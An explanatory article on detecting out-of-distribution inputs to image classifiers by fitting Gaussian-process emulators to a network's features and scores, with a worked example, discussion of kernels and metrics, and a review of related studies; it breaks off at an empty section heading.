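# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with Gaussian-process emulators of a neural network's outputs

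## The detection problem and how a Gaussian process reports uncertainty

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing that an input to a trained model comes from a different source than the model's training data. Inputs from the training source are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). A typical OOD input shows an object from a class the network never learned, such as a picture of an airplane given to a network trained to tell cats from dogs. The network still labels the airplane a cat or a dog, often with high confidence. In driving or medical diagnosis, a person or another machine may act on an incorrect label, so it helps to detect such inputs first.

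Chen, Sung and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*, proposed a detector that leaves the classifier unchanged and fits a statistical model, called an emulator, to its outputs. The emulator consists of one Gaussian process (GP) per class. A GP is a probability distribution over functions, and it gives a variance with every prediction. Each GP learns to predict the classifier's output for one class from the classifier's intermediate values. The detector uses high variance in the prediction for a new input as evidence that the input is out-of-distribution.

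### Why a classifier can be confident about an unknown object

A classifier network passes an input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers at a chosen inner layer are the input's features. From the features at the penultimate layer, the last but one, the final layer computes one number per class: the unconstrained score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores f₁, f₂, … into probabilities:

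pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

These probabilities always sum to one and depend only on the gaps between scores. If a photograph of a cat scores 10 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", softmax gives 99.8% for "cat". A photograph of an airplane that scores 2 and −4 also gets 99.8% for "cat", because the gap is again 6 and there is no output for "neither".

An airplane may not produce a gap, because training pushes the network to separate cats from dogs and doesn't constrain how it handles airplanes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that if an airplane shares some of the features that separate the two animals, the network may classify it confidently. They trained a small image network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', because the network had never needed to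 tell the two apart. A standard detector based on distances between features did barely better than chance.

Extrapolation is another cause. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that in a ReLU network, multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger factor makes the softmax probability of the top class tend to 1. ReLU networks are a very common type in which each unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The scaled input eventually stays inside one region, where the scores change in proportion to the factor, each at its own rate, so the top score's lead grows without limit. The theorem requires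 only that no two classes have identical linear coefficients in a region, which is almost always true of a normally trained network.

The same paper reports the opposite result for radial basis function networks. Their scores are sums of terms that decay with distance from the training points, so all scores approach zero far from the data and the probabilities become nearly equal. Gaussian processes with the kernel described below have this decay too.

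The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded and an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence directly. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave its top class an average probability of 0.95 on new CIFAR-10 images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers. A network trained on handwritten digits averaged 0.82 on a set that includes handwritten letters. Confidence was lower on these unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, but still far too high.

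In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) argue that the usual criticism of softmax confidence as an OOD detector goes too far. Softmax confidence detects OOD images moderately well, and methods designed to capture uncertainty typically improve on it only a little. They attribute this to the deep network acting as a filter. An OOD image seldom contains the patterns the network responds to, at least not in the usual combinations, so its final-layer features tend to be small or oddly mixed, and both tend to lower the confidence. Their diagnostic experiments suggest that when softmax confidence fails, the cause is less often extrapolation than overlap between the features of training data and OOD data.

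A GP emulator that becomes uncertain far from its data can correct for extrapolation. But if a dog and a cat have practically the same features, the emulator receives practically the same input for both, and no choice of kernel will separate them.

### Building a detector without outliers

Nearly every detector computes an outlier score s(x) for an input x and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold γ. Detectors differ in how they compute s and in what data they need to set its parameters and the threshold. ODIN, a well-known detector from 2018, divides the network's logits by a constant before softmax and slightly perturbs the image. Users usually choose the constant, the size of the perturbation and the threshold by testing the detector on OOD examples.

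Chen and colleagues rule this out. They require the parameters and the threshold to be set from in-distribution data alone, because a developer often has no sample of the inputs that will cause trouble later. They take the idea from statistical quality control, where a factory records how a measurement varies during normal production, sets control limits, and raises an alarm when a new item falls outside them. The factory does not need to collect defective items to set these limits.

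Borrowing outliers from another source is only a partial solution, because a detector trained on them may miss outliers of other kinds. Li and colleagues trained a network to separate keyboards from porcupines and gave it an extra class for everything else, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Tuning a threshold on chosen outliers can lead to a similar mistake. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, note that many benchmarks in effect use a different threshold for each foreign dataset, which a detector in real use cannot do.

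Without outliers, we can estimate how many in-distribution inputs a given threshold would reject, but not how many out-of-distribution inputs it would catch.

### Measuring detection

Four measures recur in the literature. The acceptance rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector accepts, and the detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. Raising the threshold on the outlier score increases the acceptance rate but lowers the detection rate, so neither means much alone. FPR95 combines them by measuring the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher outlier score than a random in-distribution input, so 50% is equivalent to guessing and 100% is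 perfect separation.

AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. When Hein and colleagues used softmax confidence to tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC was 85%, but the FPR95 was 78%, so a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images would have caught only 22% of the house numbers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show that even a detector with a perfect AUROC can produce scores so close together that a slight shift of the threshold ruins the result.

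Papers also disagree about which group is "positive". The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives the in-distribution inputs that name, as do Chen and colleagues. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) gives it to the OOD inputs. The familiar abbreviations then trade places:

| Quantity | In-distribution is positive | OOD is positive |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution inputs accepted (acceptance rate) | true positive rate | true negative rate |
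| OOD inputs flagged (detection rate) | true negative rate | true positive rate |
| In-distribution inputs flagged | false negative rate | false positive rate |
| OOD inputs accepted | false positive rate | false negative rate |

Swapping which class counts as positive leaves AUROC unchanged if the direction of the score is also reversed, but it changes a detector's FPR95. With OOD inputs as positives, FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found published benchmarks whose FPR95 figures differ in this way, so readers should check the definition before comparing two papers.

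### Gaussian process regression

Regression predicts a number from an input. Fitting a straight line does this by choosing a slope and an intercept. A GP instead starts from a distribution over whole functions and keeps the ones that agree with the data. The standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), formally defines a GP in its chapter *Regression* by requiring the function's values at any finite set of points to jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution. A mean at each point and a covariance for every pair of points determine this distribution.

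Before seeing data, the user chooses a prior. Its mean is usually zero everywhere. Its covariance is the prior variance τ² times a kernel, which states how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated. Chen and colleagues use the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² / θⱼ),

where xⱼ is the j-th feature and θⱼ its length-scale setting. The correlation is 1 when the points coincide and falls quickly as they separate; a large θⱼ makes it fall more slowly along feature j. Conventions vary here. Rasmussen and Williams put a factor of one half in the exponent and divide the distance by a length-scale ℓ before squaring, so their ℓ corresponds to θ = 2ℓ².

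The prediction follows from the rule for conditioning one normal variable on another. With a single training point, whose value is z and whose correlation with the new point is r, the prediction has mean r·z and variance τ²(1 − r²). When the two points are close, r is near 1, so the mean is close to z and the variance is close to 0. As the new point moves away, r falls toward 0 and the prediction returns to the prior.

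With n training points the same rule needs matrices. Let z be the column of n known values, K the n-by-n table of kernel values between training points, and k(x) the column of kernel values between the new point x and each training point. Then

predictive mean: μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ z

predictive variance: σ²(x) = τ² [1 − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)]

The factor K⁻¹ accounts for redundancy, since two training points close together carry little more information than one. At a training point, the formulas return the known value with zero variance. Far from all training points, every entry of k(x) approaches zero, so the mean returns to zero and the variance to τ². Gramacy (2020) points out in *Gaussian Process Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Surrogates*, that the variance does not grow beyond this value.

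This behavior depends on the kernel, so not every GP has it. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, plotted the predictive uncertainty around two clusters of points. With a squared exponential kernel, the uncertainty was low on the clusters and high elsewhere, as a detector requires. With the kernel that corresponds to an infinitely wide ReLU network, it followed the data much less closely.

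### An example with two training points

Suppose there is one feature and two training inputs, at 0 and 1, with scores of 10 and 9. The kernel is exp(−d²) for inputs a distance d apart, and the prior mean is zero. The two training inputs are one unit apart, so their correlation is exp(−1) ≈ 0.368.

The product K⁻¹z is a pair of weights w₁ and w₂ that solves

w₁ + 0.368 w₂ = 10

0.368 w₁ + w₂ = 9

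The solution is w₁ = 7.74 and w₂ = 6.15. The predictive mean is therefore a sum of two bumps, one over each training point:

μ(x) = 7.74 exp(−x²) + 6.15 exp(−(x − 1)²)

At x = 0.5, halfway between the points, both kernel values are exp(−0.25) = 0.779. The mean is 0.779 × (7.74 + 6.15), or about 10.8. This is higher than either training score because a smooth curve that rises from zero to 10, passes through 9 and returns to zero peaks between the two points. To get the variance, we solve the same two equations with 0.779 on the right-hand side of each. Both weights are 0.569, so the variance is 1 − 2 × 0.779 × 0.569 = 0.11, or about 11% of the prior variance.

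At x = 3 the kernel values are exp(−9) = 0.0001 and exp(−4) = 0.018. The mean is about 0.1 and the variance is 99.96% of the prior variance, so the two training points provide almost no information about the output there. Most of the increase in variance happens within one unit of the last training point. At x = 2, the variance has already reached 85% of the prior variance.

Suppose the feature comes from the penultimate layer of a network. The final layer is linear, so the network's score lies on the straight line through the two training scores, and at x = 3 it is exactly 7. The GP's prediction of 0.1 is badly wrong, but this doesn't hurt detection, because the GP's variance indicates that the prediction is unreliable, which the network's score of 7 can't do for the input.

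### From simulators to classifiers

Emulators come from the statistics of computer experiments. A simulation of a physical system can be too slow to run at every setting an engineer cares about. So the engineer runs it at a limited number of settings, fits a GP to the results and uses the GP as an emulator, or stand-in, for the simulation at the other settings. Many simulators are deterministic (the same settings always produce the same result), and a GP that passes exactly through the known results suits them well. Gramacy mentions that GPs also appeal to this community because their variance grows away from existing runs. An engineer can see where the emulator is unreliable and run the real simulation there.

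A trained classifier is normally deterministic as well, so the same formulas apply. Implementations often add a very small number to the diagonal of K to keep the inversion numerically stable. *GP-Adapter* (Saito, Ogata and Hiroi, 2026), a related detector with a GP for each class, uses one millionth.

Out-of-distribution detection uses the emulator for a different purpose. A classifier takes little compute to run, and its score for a new input is already available before the GP is evaluated. The GP's predictive mean therefore saves no work, and the variance, which only qualified the prediction in the older use, becomes the main product. An engineer can also spread simulation runs evenly over the settings of interest, whereas a classifier's training inputs lie wherever the network's features place them, usually in one cluster per class. High variance means to an engineer that the emulator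 needs another run, but in detection it means that the input is probably out-of-distribution. That is a further inference, and it holds only if out-of-distribution inputs land away from the clusters.

### The procedure in five steps

Chen and colleagues turn this into a detector as follows. The figures come from their experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in ten classes.

1. Extract the features. Run in-distribution inputs through the finished classifier and record, for each, the features at the chosen layer and the unconstrained scores. Keep some of the inputs out of the GP fit as a validation set. The MNIST experiment used 32 features per image, with 10,000 images for training and 2,000 for validation.

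2. Fit one GP per class. The GP for the digit 3 receives only images of 3s, with their features as inputs and their scores for "3" as the values to predict. Maximum likelihood sets the prior variance and the length-scales.

3. Compute an outlier score. The classifier assigns an input to a class, and the GP for that class returns a predictive mean and variance. The score measures how far this prediction lies from the predictions for validation inputs of the same class.

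4. Set the thresholds. Score the validation inputs and take, for each class, the value that 95% of them stay below, if 95% is the acceptance rate wanted.

5. Test the detector. With the GPs and thresholds fixed, run it on new in-distribution inputs to check the acceptance rate, and on OOD inputs to find the detection rate. This is the first point at which the procedure uses any OOD data.

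## What the predictive variance measures

The formula for the predictive variance, σ²(x) = τ² [1 − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)], does not contain z, the column of scores that the GP learns to predict. With the length-scales and the prior variance τ² fixed, we could replace the network's scores with random numbers and get the same variance at every input. This is because observing one of two jointly normal variables shifts the mean of the other by an amount that depends on the observed value, but reduces its variance by a fraction that depends only on their correlation.

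In the example with training points at 0 and 1, the scores were 10 and 9, and the variance halfway between the points was 11% of the prior variance. If the second score were −9, the predictive mean at the halfway point would drop from 10.8 to 0.6. The variance would still be 11%, although the network's output would change by 19 between the two points.

The predictive variance measures how far an input's features lie from the training features, not how uncertain the network's answer is. A blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog gets a low variance if the training data contain cats with similar features. A photograph of an airplane gets a high variance if its features lie far from those of the training cats, even when the network gives "cat" a softmax probability of 99.8%.

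Chen and colleagues derive an inequality that makes the dependence on distance explicit for the squared exponential kernel:

σ²(x) ≥ τ² [1 − n exp(−2d²) / λ]

Here n is the number of training points, and d is the distance from x to the nearest of them, after dividing each feature difference by √θⱼ. The smallest eigenvalue of K is λ, which approaches zero when training points are nearly identical. In the example λ is 0.632, so at x = 3, where d = 2, the variance is at least 99.9% of its prior value. With thousands of tightly clustered training points, λ is tiny and the inequality gives a useful lower bound only when d is large.

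### What the emulated scores still contribute

The scores affect the variance indirectly, through the kernel settings fitted by maximum likelihood. For given length-scales, the estimated prior variance is zᵀK⁻¹z / n, which is 66 for scores of 10 and 9, and 143 for scores of 10 and −9. Erratic scores therefore raise the variance, but by the same factor everywhere, so they cannot change which of two inputs to the same GP has the higher variance.

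The length-scales can change that order. If a feature has little effect on the score, maximum likelihood tends to give it a long length-scale, so distance along that feature barely affects the variance. The distance measure then depends mostly on the features the classifier uses, but an outlier that differs from the training data only in the other features keeps a low variance and can be missed.

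Length-scales are hard to learn when a GP has no network scores to emulate. In *Nonparametric One-class Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2013), Kemmler, Rodner and colleagues built single-class detectors by giving every training example the target 1. A constant function fits these targets perfectly, so the likelihood keeps rising as the kernel gets wider, and the optimizer either moves toward an infinitely wide kernel or crashes. For one task they used a rule of thumb instead, setting the length-scale to the median distance between training points. A network's scores vary from image to image, which gives the GP variation to fit. At the penultimate layer, though, each score is an exactly linear function of the features, which is almost as smooth as a constant, so the likelihood probably still favors long length-scales to some extent.

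The predictive mean, which also enters the outlier score, does depend on z, but it too mostly reflects the input's location. The correct-class scores within a class are roughly similar in size, and Kemmler and colleagues show that with equal targets the mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, one per training point. The network's score for the new input is used only to help decide which class's GP to use.

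Kemmler and colleagues tested the variance without any emulation, setting every target to 1. They used Caltech 101, a set of photographs in 101 categories, with 15 training images per category. With color features, the variance reached an average AUROC of 76.6%, against 73.6% for the mean and at most 74.6% for a standard method that encloses the training data in a sphere. With features based on gray-scale edges, all of them scored about 69%. On 1,000 ImageNet categories, they found no significant difference between the variance, the mean, the sphere and a plain density estimate. Useful detection is therefore possible without network scores. Chen and colleagues do not report a run with constant targets, which would show how much the scores add.

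### The link to density estimation

A kernel density estimate places a small bump on every training point and adds the bumps up, so it is high where training points are plentiful. Henning and colleagues connect it to the GP by rewriting the variance as

σ²(x) = τ² [1 − Σᵢ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ)], where βᵢ(x) = Σⱼ (K⁻¹)ᵢⱼ k(x, xⱼ)

With a squared exponential kernel, each k(x, xᵢ) is a bump centered on the training point xᵢ. The sum of these bumps, weighted by βᵢ, looks like a density estimate, and the predictive variance is a constant minus that sum.

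The match is close when the training points are far apart relative to the length-scales. K is then nearly the identity matrix, each weight βᵢ is nearly k(x, xᵢ), and

σ²(x) ≈ τ² [1 − Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)²]

Squaring a squared exponential kernel gives another squared exponential kernel with half the θ. The sum is therefore an ordinary kernel density estimate with somewhat narrower bumps, up to a constant factor.

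The analogy is less accurate when training points lie close together. The weights βᵢ can be negative, although Henning and colleagues state that they never are. In the two-point example, the weights at x = 2 are 0.42 for the training point at 1 and −0.14 for the one at 0.

Redundancy among training points matters more in practice. If n training points sit at almost the same place, and we add a noise variance of η times the prior variance to the diagonal of K, the variance remaining there is η/(n + η) of the prior variance. When η is one millionth, one training point removes almost all the variance and 99 more make no visible difference, whereas a density estimate would be a hundred times higher with a hundred points than with one. When η = 1, one point leaves 50% of the variance and a hundred leave about 1%, so the variance does depend on the number of points when the noise is substantial.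 If η is large enough to dominate K, the inverse is close to the identity matrix divided by η, which gives the density formula again, divided by η.

When an emulator is fitted with almost no noise, its predictive variance depends mainly on whether there is training data nearby, and much less on how much. This helps with rare but legitimate inputs, such as a handwritten 7 with a crossbar, which need only a few similar training examples to get a low variance. But a single corrupted training image can also give nearby inputs a low variance.

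### The link to Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the mean of a dataset, relative to the data's spread in that direction. Detectors often apply it directly to a network's features. Kemmler and colleagues, crediting Pękalska and Haasdonk, point out that the GP variance is also a Mahalanobis distance, but in a different space.

Any kernel can be written as an inner product, k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), where φ transforms the input into a vector that may have infinitely many components. The space of these vectors is the kernel's feature space, which is distinct from the features of the network. To center the kernel, subtract the mean of the transformed training points from every vector. Let Φ be the matrix whose columns are the centered training vectors and v the centered vector for the new input. Then K = ΦᵀΦ, and C = ΦΦᵀ is n times the covariance matrix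 of the training vectors. Multiplying out shows that

Φ(K + ηI) = (C + ηI)Φ, and therefore Φ(K + ηI)⁻¹ = (C + ηI)⁻¹Φ

Substituting this into the variance formula, with noise η and the prior scale τ² set to 1, gives

σ²(x) = vᵀv − vᵀΦ(K + ηI)⁻¹Φᵀv = vᵀ[I − (C + ηI)⁻¹C]v = η vᵀ(C + ηI)⁻¹v

The last expression is a squared Mahalanobis distance from the training mean, times a constant. The noise term keeps C + ηI invertible.

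The emulator of Chen and colleagues does not center its kernel. The algebra still works, but the predictive variance then measures distance from the origin of the kernel's feature space instead of from the mean of the data. This does little harm with a squared exponential kernel. Every φ(x) has length 1, because k(x, x) = 1, and the vectors for two distant inputs are nearly perpendicular. The vector for an input far from the training data therefore points in a direction that the training vectors hardly cover, which makes the variance at that input high.

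### Kernels that give misleading variance

With a linear kernel, k(x, x′) = xᵀx′, the transformation φ leaves the input unchanged, so the origin is the point where all features are zero. Suppose there is one feature, with training points at 4 and 5, and η = 1. The formula above, without centering, gives σ²(x) = x²/(4² + 5² + 1) = x²/42. The variance is 0.48 at 4.5, in the middle of the data, but 0.02 at 1, zero at 0, and 9.5 at 20. It grows with the length of the feature vector, whether or not there is training data nearby. This is particularly bad for detection because, as Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu observed, OOD images often produce small final-layer features, and a linear kernel would give such images lower variance than the training data.

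Kernels derived from neural networks can have a related problem. A randomly initialized network with infinitely wide layers is a GP, and its activation function determines the kernel. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) give the kernel formulas in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, which extends the earlier study by Henning and colleagues. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, two inputs and the standard settings of their experiments, the prior variance is 1.5 + ‖x‖²/4. It is 1.5 at the origin, 3.5 at (2, 2) and 9.5 at (4, 4). The kernel also depends on the angle between two inputs, and its values did not track the distance between them. The density argument fails here because it requires both a constant prior variance and a kernel that decreases with distance.

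Some activation functions do better. A network with cosine activations has a kernel close to the squared exponential kernel for suitable settings. So does a network of radial basis functions, but only for inputs of moderate length, because its prior variance shrinks farther from the origin.

High variance away from the data comes from the chosen kernel, and Bayesian inference alone does not provide it. D'Angelo and Henning illustrate this with a model that contains only two functions, which differ everywhere. Once the data rule out one of them, no uncertainty remains, even where there is no data.

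They also found a case where the kernel that predicted more accurately was worse for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. When they fitted GPs to 35 noisy points from a sine wave, a periodic kernel had about half the test error of the squared exponential kernel (0.014 against 0.029) because it encodes the fact that the pattern repeats. For the same reason, its predictive variance stayed low far outside the data. An emulator that predicts the network's scores more accurately may likewise be a worse detector.

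### Experiments with different kernels

The squared exponential kernel did better in the experiments on two clusters, and also on a harder arrangement of points. Henning and colleagues drew 50 training points from two concentric rings, leaving no data in the center or in the gap between the rings. The squared exponential kernel gave high uncertainty in both places, while the ReLU kernel did not. Small finite ReLU networks, whose weights they sampled by a simulation method, behaved much like the infinitely wide ones.

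The advantage disappeared on images. D'Angelo and Henning trained GPs on the raw pixels of handwritten digits, using 1,000 images of two digits at a time, such as 0 and 1. They used the predictive uncertainty to detect the other eight digits and clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. The length-scale ℓ follows the textbook convention, in which θ = 2ℓ².

| Kernel | Accuracy on the two digits | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
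|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, ℓ = 1 | 99.4% | 84.9% | 89.3% |
| Squared exponential, ℓ = 5 | 99.5% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Squared exponential, ℓ = 10 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 99.0% |
| ReLU network, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 88.4% | 99.5% |

The results for other digits varied by about six percentage points between digit pairs, so the small differences in that column mean little. The ReLU kernel did slightly better on clothing, possibly because clothing images have more bright pixels than digit images, which gives the pixel vector a larger norm and raises the ReLU prior variance. If so, the advantage is a coincidence, and a dataset of dim images could reverse it.

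D'Angelo and Henning attribute the squared exponential kernel's loss of its lead to measuring distance between images pixel by pixel. With a short length-scale, some in-distribution test images fall outside the low-variance region, and with a long one, some out-of-distribution images fall inside it. No length-scale avoids both errors, because some out-of-distribution images are closer in pixel distance to the training images than some in-distribution test images are. They suggest a kernel based on a better measure of image similarity. The emulator uses distance between the network's features for a similar purpose, so it can only be as good as those features.

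### Is distance from the training features the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on a classifier do not test whether an input comes from a different distribution. Some test whether the input's features are far from the training features, and others test whether the model is uncertain which known label applies. The researchers argue that no adjustment to the scoring rule can fix this mismatch.

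A GP emulator's predictive variance measures an input's distance from the training data, so the argument about label uncertainty mostly doesn't apply to it, even though the variance is also described as uncertainty. That argument rests partly on ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several classes. The model's confidence in any one label is rightly low for these photographs, and detectors based on that confidence separated them from out-of-distribution images with an AUROC of only about 60%. A GP can give such photographs a low variance if the training data contain similar ones.

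The argument about features applies fully. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate in-distribution features from OOD features, using labeled examples of both, which no real detector could do. Even this "oracle" made errors on hard datasets. With features from a very large vision model pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than five points short of perfect on images from classes outside the standard 1,000 of ImageNet. A nonlinear detector such as a GP could in principle separate features that a linear classifier cannot, so Li and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call this shortfall irreducible. But the error remains where features coincide, as with the dogs and cats described earlier. Researchers call the extreme case feature collapse.

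Even when the features contain the necessary information, a detector may have no way to identify which of them to use. Li and colleagues reduced the features to a few combinations, using the OOD data to choose how many. This raised the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector by more than ten percentage points on average. However, the combinations that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. The blind spot in the GP's length-scales comes from the same difficulty in choosing features.

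Another result casts doubt on the density interpretation. Li and colleagues fitted normal distributions to the features of each ImageNet class, then deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariance matrix step by step toward the identity. Detection improved at every step. Their explanation is that the probability of an input being OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), and a density model supplies only the denominator. Suppose in-distribution values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and outliers follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A value of −3 is very rare in the training data, but it is almost certainly in-distribution because it is even rarer among outliers. A GP trained on typical in-distribution values would probably flag it as OOD.

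The best answer to this is that a developer without examples of outliers cannot know the numerator, the density of outliers. If outliers were spread evenly over the feature space, the ratio would depend only on p(x), and flagging the inputs with the lowest density would be the best possible rule. An even spread is a natural guess when nothing is known about the outliers, but it depends on the choice of features and length-scales, since outliers spread evenly over one set of features will usually be uneven over another. Li and colleagues concede that what counts as OOD is ultimately up to the user, and D'Angelo and Henning note that no universal mathematical definition exists. A method can hardly be faulted for missing a kind of outlier that nobody has specified, but its users need to know what it measures.

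Li and colleagues also criticize Bayesian uncertainty for shrinking as training data accumulate. With a Bayesian final layer on fixed features, they found that detection got worse as the training set grew. This is less of a problem for the emulator. A Bayesian linear layer behaves like a GP with a linear kernel, whose variance shrinks everywhere when data are added. In the example above, more training points would increase the 42 in x²/42. With a squared exponential kernel of fixed length-scale, new points inside an existing cluster barely affect the variance several length-scales away. More data can still worsen detection of inputs closer to the training data. Kemmler and colleagues saw the AUROC of the predictive mean fall on photographs of leopards once they used more than eight training images, and they argue that the kernel should become narrower as the training set grows.

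In practice, the objection matters most for near outliers, which closely resemble the training data. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that distance-based detectors find far outliers easily but do worse on near ones. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein describe Mahalanobis distance on features as one of the most effective methods at ImageNet scale, although its performance varies a lot between models. They trace this variation to differences in the length of the feature vectors, and largely fix the problem by rescaling all vectors to the same length.

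Some apparent failures come from the benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "OOD" set included a class the model had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 33% to 91%. However, the paper also reports, on a different set of tests, the same kind of gap that Li and colleagues found between an oracle that has seen outliers and a detector that has not, so it does not present the correction as a rebuttal of their work.

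Better features narrow the gap. Li and colleagues compared 54 image models and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Varied pretraining also helped, because a network that has learned to distinguish many kinds of objects is more likely to have features that separate a new kind from the familiar ones. The largest gains came when the pretraining data included images like the supposed outliers, which were therefore effectively not new to those models.

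## Choosing the features and the scores to emulate

A GP emulator takes features as input and predicts the network's outputs. The choice of features matters more than the choice of outputs, because the outputs affect the predictive variance only through the fitted kernel settings.

### Features instead of pixels

In the larger of their two experiments, Chen and colleagues used the 32 features of an inner layer as the GP's inputs. A GP could in principle take the image's 3 × 324 × 324 = 314,928 pixel values instead, but it would need a length-scale for each one, estimated from 10,000 training images.

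Detection needs outliers to lie farther from the training data than new in-distribution inputs do. Pixel distance does not ensure this, as D'Angelo and Henning found with handwritten digits. For example, shifting a photograph of a cat by a few pixels changes most pixel values, even though the photograph still shows the same cat. Chen and colleagues note one advantage of using pixels, which is that a picture of a foreign object always differs from every training picture, so the distance between them is never zero. However, the same is true of a new picture of a familiar object.

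A trained classifier usually responds much less to such shifts, so distances between its features reflect content better, though how much better depends on the network. Liu, Lin and colleagues warn in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* that distances between features in common networks are not guaranteed to be meaningful.

### Unconstrained scores instead of probabilities

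The emulator could predict either the unconstrained scores or the softmax probabilities. Once the top score is far above the others, increasing it further barely changes its softmax probability. In a ten-class network whose other nine scores are zero, raising the top score from 10 to 20 raises its probability by only 0.0004, from 0.9996 to 0.99999998. The probability changes much more when the scores are closer together, and raising the top score from 1 to 3 raises its probability from 0.23 to 0.69.

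Chen and colleagues emulate the unconstrained scores to avoid "potential non-smoothness" from the softmax step. Softmax is mathematically smooth, but its outputs can be flat almost everywhere and steep in one region. Such a function is hard for this GP to fit because each feature has a single length-scale across the whole feature space.

In this design, the flat part is probably the main problem. Each GP receives only images of its own class, and the network classifies nearly all of them confidently, so nearly every target would be just under 1. Kemmler and colleagues could not learn a length-scale because their targets were constant, and these targets would be close to constant. Unconstrained scores vary more from image to image. Their larger size does not in itself help, because multiplying every target by a constant multiplies the GP's mean and standard deviation by the same constant.

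One weakness of the scores is that their overall level, which the emulator learns, may be partly arbitrary. Softmax uses only the differences between scores, so training on labels does not fix that level. Subtracting the average of an image's ten scores from each of them would remove the arbitrary part, but Chen and colleagues use the scores as they are. They also report no run with probabilities, so the size of the benefit from using scores instead is unknown.

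### The last layer is linear

If h(x) is the column of penultimate features, the network computes the score for class k as

fₖ(x) = wₖᵀ h(x) + bₖ

where the weights wₖ and the constant bₖ are stored in the network. An emulator on penultimate features therefore learns a function that is already known exactly. Even someone who could not read the weights could recover them from 33 images with 32 features each, by solving linear equations, provided that no image is redundant. A GP with a linear kernel and a constant term, fitted to the same 33 images without noise, would have zero variance everywhere, even for an airplane. High variance from a squared exponential emulator at this layer therefore comes from a kernel that ignores the known linear form.

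The scores are a nonlinear function of an earlier layer's features, and the emulator has to learn that function. Its length-scales can then reflect which features the later layers use, whereas linear targets tend to favor long length-scales for all features. Chen and colleagues describe their layer only by its width, so it is unclear whether their scores are linear or nonlinear in its features.

### How many features

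An emulator can classify an input by choosing the class whose GP predicts the highest score. Chen and colleagues recommend using the largest number of features at which the emulator still classifies about as accurately as the network. They reason that more features give an outlier more ways to differ from the training data, but too many make the GP slow and hard to fit.

Adding features also lowers the kernel value between similar images. Suppose the squared difference between a new in-distribution image and its nearest training image, divided by θ, is 0.02 for each feature. With 32 features, the kernel value is exp(−0.64) = 0.53. With 512 features, it is exp(−10.24) = 0.00004, and the GP treats the image as out-of-distribution unless the length-scales grow to compensate. The accuracy condition protects against this kind of bad fit, but it does not test whether outliers stay separate from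 in-distribution images.

Both experiments used 32 features, which Chen and colleagues take to indicate that the dimension need not depend on the network's architecture or on the outliers. Two experiments cannot show this when neither tried another dimension. Thirty-two is also small for a standard network. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 512 penultimate features, so a user would have to compress them, for instance by projecting them onto the directions in which the training features vary most (their principal components).

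Chen and colleagues also checked the 32 features by plotting them in two dimensions, together with the outliers from the test datasets, using t-SNE and UMAP, which try to keep neighboring points together. The digits formed ten clusters with the outliers mostly apart from them, while the ImageNet plot showed some overlap. Chen and colleagues recommend such plots for choosing a layer when outliers are available. This is reasonable, but the choice then no longer relies on in-distribution data alone, and testing on the same outliers would make the detector look better than it is. They kept 32 features despite the overlap, so the plots may not have influenced the choice, but using them casts doubt on the claim that no OOD data entered the validation. The plots are also weak evidence of how well a GP would perform, since neither method faithfully preserves the distances between clusters.

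### Feature collapse

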